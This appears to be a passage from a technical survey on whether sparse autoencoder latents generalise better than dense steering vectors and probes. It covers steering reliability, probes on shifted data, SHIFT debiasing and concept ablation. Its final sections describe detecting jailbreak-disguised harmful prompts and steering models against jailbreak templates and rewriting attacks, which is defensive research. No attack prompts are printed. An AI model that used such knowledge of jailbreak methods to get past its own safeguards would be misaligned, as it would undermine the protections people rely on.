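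A steering vector can work well on average but fail on individual inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) looked for such failures in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, using 40 multiple-choice datasets, most of them about a single trait or behaviour of the model. Each question has two possible answers, one of which fits the behaviour. They computed a difference-in-means vector for each dataset, added it at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and measured how strongly the model preferred the fitting answer. This preference should rise with strength if steering works, but on several datasets it fell for almost half of the questions.

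The answer format is part of the explanation. A vector that only made the model favour the letter B would help on questions where B is the fitting answer and harm on the rest, giving a reversal rate of 50%. Tan and colleagues had randomised the letters, so a preference for one letter should have cancelled out of the average. Even so, many vectors worked better when the fitting answer had a particular letter, and the favoured letter differed between behaviours. This bias and a similar one between "Yes" and "No" explained much of the variation between questions on some datasets, but left most of it unexplained on others.

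*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on 36 of these datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering moved the model's preference in the wrong direction on about a third of all questions, with rates ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. These figures include any movement in the wrong direction, however small, so the model's answer did not necessarily change.

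They also tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, such as with or without instructions and worked examples. All seven had a positive effect on average and none was clearly best, although the resulting vectors had cosine similarities as low as 0.07. The dataset mattered more. Steering was more reliable when the differences between individual pairs of activations pointed in similar directions, and when the positive and negative activations were well separated along the steering vector. Researchers can check both before steering the model.

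In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a thesis on the same experiments, Braun concludes that a constant vector is too simple for behaviours that the model represents non-linearly. An SAE atom added at constant strength has the same limitation because it is also a constant vector. Neither Tan and colleagues nor Braun and colleagues steered with latents, so the reversal rates they report are a reason to distrust average effects but not to prefer sparse dictionaries.

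Tan and colleagues also computed steering vectors from plain questions and applied them to questions with an added instruction that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Datasets that were easy to steer with plain prompts were mostly easy to steer with the altered ones too, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama 2 7B and 0.69 for Qwen 1.5 14B. The average effect was smaller with the altered prompts, especially for Qwen.

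Vectors also tended to transfer less well when the added instruction had changed the model's unsteered behaviour more. This relationship was weak, but it is a concern because people usually steer a model towards something it doesn't already do. The shift was mild, since the questions and their format stayed the same. These results show that dense vectors can still work when the instructions change, but not how well they work on a new subject or a different kind of text.

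### One latent across five kinds of question

A latent that stands for a single concept should respond wherever the concept occurs. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, tested this with answerability, that is, whether a question can be answered from the information available. They used public SAEs for Gemma 2 with 131,000 latents and five datasets:

- SQuAD, which has passages with questions that they do or don't answer.
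- IDK, which has questions in the same style.
- BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about a passage.
- Equations, some of which contain a variable with no given value.
- Questions about the age of a person, who may or may not be a celebrity.

They searched for the latents that best predicted answerability on 2,000 SQuAD examples, fitted only a scale and a threshold to each, and applied them to the other datasets. As a baseline, they trained linear probes on the raw activations from the same examples.

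On SQuAD, the best latents at layer 31 were about 80% accurate and the probe about 90%. Results on the other datasets varied widely. The probe and several latents did well on equations. A few latents matched the probe on IDK and did reasonably well on celebrities, where the probe did badly. The latents failed on BoolQ. Most scores were worse at layer 20, and searching for latents on BoolQ instead of SQuAD often made transfer even worse.

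Layer 20 had better latents for BoolQ, equations and celebrities, but the search on SQuAD did not select them. Combining several latents raised accuracy on SQuAD but did not improve on the best single latent on the other datasets. So part of the problem is choosing latents. Labels from one kind of text aren't enough to distinguish a latent for answerability in general from one for the form answerability takes in that text, a weakness that dense vectors share.

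### Sparse probes on 113 tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 yes-or-no classification tasks on Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they trained a classifier on the latents whose average values differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 of them. They compared these classifiers with five ordinary methods applied to raw activations, including logistic regression.

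Comparing the best of many SAE probes with one baseline would favour the SAEs, because the best of many scores is partly luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tested whether adding SAE probes to the other available methods improved results. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and recorded its score on test data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With plenty of balanced data, they chose SAE probes for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including these probes slightly lowered the average test score.

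They had expected SAEs to help under harder conditions, where a small set of meaningful latents might prevent overfitting. But SAEs gave no meaningful average gain with as few as two training examples, with classes as unbalanced as 5% to 95%, or with up to half of the labels flipped.

The test on shifted data used probes trained on eight ordinary datasets, but with changed test examples. Three test sets were in another language, three had altered names or cartoon characters in place of historical figures, and two were harder versions of tests of grammar and logical entailment. Logistic regression generally did better than the SAE probe.

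One of the translated tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A latent for living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 on English text, meaning it ranked a text with the phrase above one without it 99% of the time. On French text its AUC was 0.64. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one.

The latent was therefore a nearly perfect detector of something narrower than the concept, which English data alone could not have revealed. Irrelevant latents were a smaller problem. When the researchers kept only the most relevant of eight latents, as ranked by a language model, the AUC on shifted data rose by 0.024 on this task and 0.052 on the entailment task.

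A dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences gave a more favourable result. The majority vote of three language models disagreed with a quarter of its labels. On the disputed sentences, a single latent for ungrammatical text agreed with the vote most often, followed by a probe with 128 latents and then logistic regression. One would hope for this advantage from a direction fixed in advance, because wrong labels can't change it. But the three classifiers had about the same accuracy overall, so the latent must have done somewhat worse on the sentences whose labels were right.

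### Harmful intent and new jailbreaks

In an informal research update, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a single safety-relevant task. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect prompts with harmful intent, even when a jailbreak disguises it. They used 4,046 training examples and 3,850 shifted test examples, which came from other datasets and used other jailbreaks. Both sets also included harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a request to find synonyms for the words of a dangerous question.

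The dense linear probe was almost perfect on the shifted examples. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations helped considerably, but the best single latent still did worse than the dense probe. Probes with five or more latents came close to it. They were nearly perfect on the original data but lost more accuracy under the shift than the dense probe did, although the team had predicted the opposite. Probes trained on SAE reconstructions also did slightly worse than probes trained on raw activations, so the reconstructions lacked some of the relevant information.

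The latents did help the team prepare the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best latents for telling harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless prompts contained questions. The team removed this and similar differences before the final comparison. Removing them probably helped the dense probe, which could otherwise have learned them, so the final scores don't reflect the SAE's usefulness for finding flaws in the data.

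Other methods can also expose spurious correlations. Kantamneni and colleagues had an SAE latent that separated ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUC of 0.82. The latent responded to punctuation, and it separated the texts because ChatGPT's more often ended in a full stop. They could have discovered this without an SAE by looking at the tokens their logistic regression responded to most strongly.

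### Would a perfect dictionary generalise better?

In a reply to the DeepMind team, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that these experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, not whether SAEs decompose activations well. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly into meaningful latents, he would not expect sparse probes to generalise much better than dense ones.

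The question-mark example shows how that hypothesis can fail. Suppose a perfect dictionary has one latent for harmful intent and another for question marks, and the question-mark latent separates the training classes slightly better. A probe limited to one latent will use that one, and will be useless once harmful prompts contain questions too. A dense probe can use both properties and keep some of its accuracy. Harmful intent might also consist of many narrower features, such as fraud, weapons and hacking. A probe with five latents would then cover the kinds of harm that were most common in training and miss the rest.

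A member of the DeepMind team answered that SAEs should be useful for tasks people care about, and that a clear performance gap suggests they did not capture the right concepts. That is a fair criticism of these SAEs as detectors. But if Marks is right, even a tie would not have counted against the quality of the dictionary. He thinks a fairer test would let people choose which latents a classifier may use, because this uses their understanding of the concepts, not just the number of latents.

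All of this evidence is indirect for editing, because it shows when a latent responds, not what adding its atom does. If the "living room" latent doesn't respond to a French text about living rooms, clamping it to zero there would do nothing, but adding its atom might still make the model write about living rooms in French. A latent that fails to detect a concept in new text therefore can't be clamped to remove it, but adding its atom may still introduce the concept.

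Success at detection doesn't reliably carry over to steering either. Dense probes won most of these comparisons, but in AxBench a linear probe's direction steered worse than an SAE latent.

### Removing latents from a biased classifier

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tested an edit on data where a correlation no longer held. They trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses, using the same kind of biased biographies as the spurious correlation removal test, with only male professors and female nurses. They then applied a method they call SHIFT (spurious human-interpretable feature trimming):

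1. Find the latents that contribute most to the classifier's accuracy on the biased data. There were 67.
2. Inspect the texts that activate each latent and the tokens that it promotes, and judge whether it is relevant to profession. They judged 55 irrelevant, most obviously those for gendered language.
3. Set the irrelevant latents to zero.
4. If necessary, train the classifier further on the same biased data with those latents still removed.

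The test data contained equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. On this data, an unbiased classifier should predict profession well and gender no better than chance.

| Accuracy (%) | Profession | Gender | Worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 latents chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
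| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

SHIFT almost matched training on balanced data, although it used no labels that separate gender from profession. A difference in means between the two classes couldn't do this, because in the biased data it contains both concepts, so removing it would also remove profession. Choosing latents by human judgement worked at least as well as choosing them with gender labels. Editing neurons instead worked much worse, even when labels were used to choose them.

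However, the experiment doesn't compare SAE latents with a dense gender direction from another source. One could compute such a direction from pairs of sentences that differ only in their pronouns and project it out of the activations. This would require labelled sentences, which the rules of the task exclude, but collecting them would take less work than training an SAE and inspecting 67 latents. The SAE latents do better than neurons, but that comparison is less important because nobody expected individual neurons to be meaningful.

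The task may also be too easy. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a critique of the experiment, shows that deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies is enough. With those words deleted, a classifier trained on layer 1 activations from the biased data reached 93.7% on the balanced data and 89.2% on the worst group. At layer 4, which Marks and colleagues used, the same deletion gave only 86.5%, so the result depends on the choice of layer.

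Much of SHIFT's success also came from latents for single words. Ten of the 55 latents belonged to an SAE placed directly after the embedding, where the model has not yet combined any words. Removing those ten gave 85.6% accuracy, compared with 84% for removing the other 45. The experiment shows that people can remove a correlation by recognising latents for gendered words. It is weaker evidence about concepts such as flattery or deception, which have no short list of words to delete.

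Marks accepts that the simple baseline lowers his confidence that SHIFT will work on harder tasks. He still thinks the approach could be valuable where no available data isolates the unwanted concept. His example is a model that might be reporting either what it believes or what it thinks a person believes, when the two give the same answers in all the training data. Another participant in the discussion doubted that this would happen often if researchers put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability. If researchers can usually create suitable data, a dense vector from well-matched pairs may be enough.

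Later versions of the test mostly change how the latents are chosen. The spurious correlation test in *SAEBench* automates the choice, and *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports needing fewer latents and much less computing time than SHIFT. That study doesn't compare its method with projecting out a dense gender direction either.

The SAE's training text is another possible source of failure. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes a hypothetical SAE trained on text in which gender and profession are strongly correlated. An edit based on one of its latents might fail on text without that correlation, because the latent could function differently there or because different latents might be needed. The synthetic experiments with new combinations of concepts give some reason to take this possibility seriously.

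### Removing directions during fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning (Casademunt et al., 2025) is meant to keep a model from learning the correlation, rather than repair a classifier afterwards. It removes unwanted directions from the activations while the model trains on a new task, so training can't use them. The directions can come from SAE latents or from principal components, which are the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most.

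This design is useful for comparing sparse and dense directions. If the edit projects out a direction, an SAE's thresholds give it no advantage, so any advantage must come from the directions themselves. Like SAE atoms, principal components need no concept labels, so they are a closer counterpart than a difference in means. The critique of SHIFT lists this work among follow-ups with promising results on more complex data, but describes all their settings as still fairly artificial.

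*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) has the same goal. It presents a theory of how such correlations enter a model during fine-tuning and a way to remove them while keeping the underlying factors, and it reports better results than previous methods on realistic tasks. This doesn't by itself favour a sparse dictionary, because removing a correlation during training depends on whether the method finds the right direction.

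### Sparse and dense edits against unseen attacks

Very few studies directly compare dense and sparse edits on shifted inputs. Joshi and colleagues did so on a small scale when they transferred a language vector from occupations to household objects, but they measured activations rather than text. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) run a more practical test, steering four models to resist jailbreaks, including types of attack not used to compute the edit.

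The CC-Delta method starts with pairs of prompts, each made up of a harmful request by itself and the same request inside a jailbreak template.

1. Encode the words of the request in both prompts with a public SAE, and average each latent over those words.
2. Subtract the averages for the jailbreak prompt from those for the plain request.
3. Discard latents that differ in more than 95% of pairs, since they probably reflect the style of the templates.
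4. Keep latents whose differences are consistent enough to pass a statistical test, and rank them by the size of the median difference relative to its variation.
5. Add α times the mean difference to each of the top n latents, decode, and restore the reconstruction error.

As with other fixed changes to a code, the last step reduces to

x′ = x + α Σ (mean difference in zᵢ) dᵢ

where the sum covers the n selected latents. The edit adds the same dense vector to every activation, including those for harmless prompts. The SAE serves only to choose that vector, and the model can run without it afterwards.

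The training data covered five jailbreak templates. The shifted test used a sixth template with a very different structure and six attacks that rewrite the request instead of wrapping it. The closest baseline was a difference-in-means vector at the same layer. For each permitted loss of general ability, Assogba and colleagues compared the methods at the settings that gave the most safety. They measured ability by MMLU score, performance on an instruction-following test, and the fluency of the answers.

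CC-Delta did better than the dense vector against the unseen attacks on all four models. The gap was largest on Llama 3.1 8B, where the dense vector badly damaged the model's general ability. Across all attacks, CC-Delta preserved ability better in 11 of 12 combinations of model and measure, and tied in the twelfth. However, its gains in safety came with roughly proportional declines in instruction-following. A fine-tuning method reached higher peak safety on three of the models, but it used about twice as much training data and its strength could not be adjusted afterwards.

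This is the strongest evidence so far that a sparse dictionary can produce an edit that generalises better. It supports building a vector from many selected latents rather than editing a single one, because effective protection often took tens to hundreds of latents. The result doesn't depend on the latents' thresholds.

The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the SAE from that of the selection procedure. Assogba and colleagues found that selecting latents both increased safety and reduced the loss of ability, but the plain dense vector was not filtered this way. CC-Delta also has two settings to adjust, the number of latents and the strength, which gives it more chances to find a good balance between safety and ability. One could test this by applying the same filter to principal components or to an SAE with random atoms. If those vectors resisted new attacks equally well, the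 filter would explain the robustness better than the learned dictionary would.
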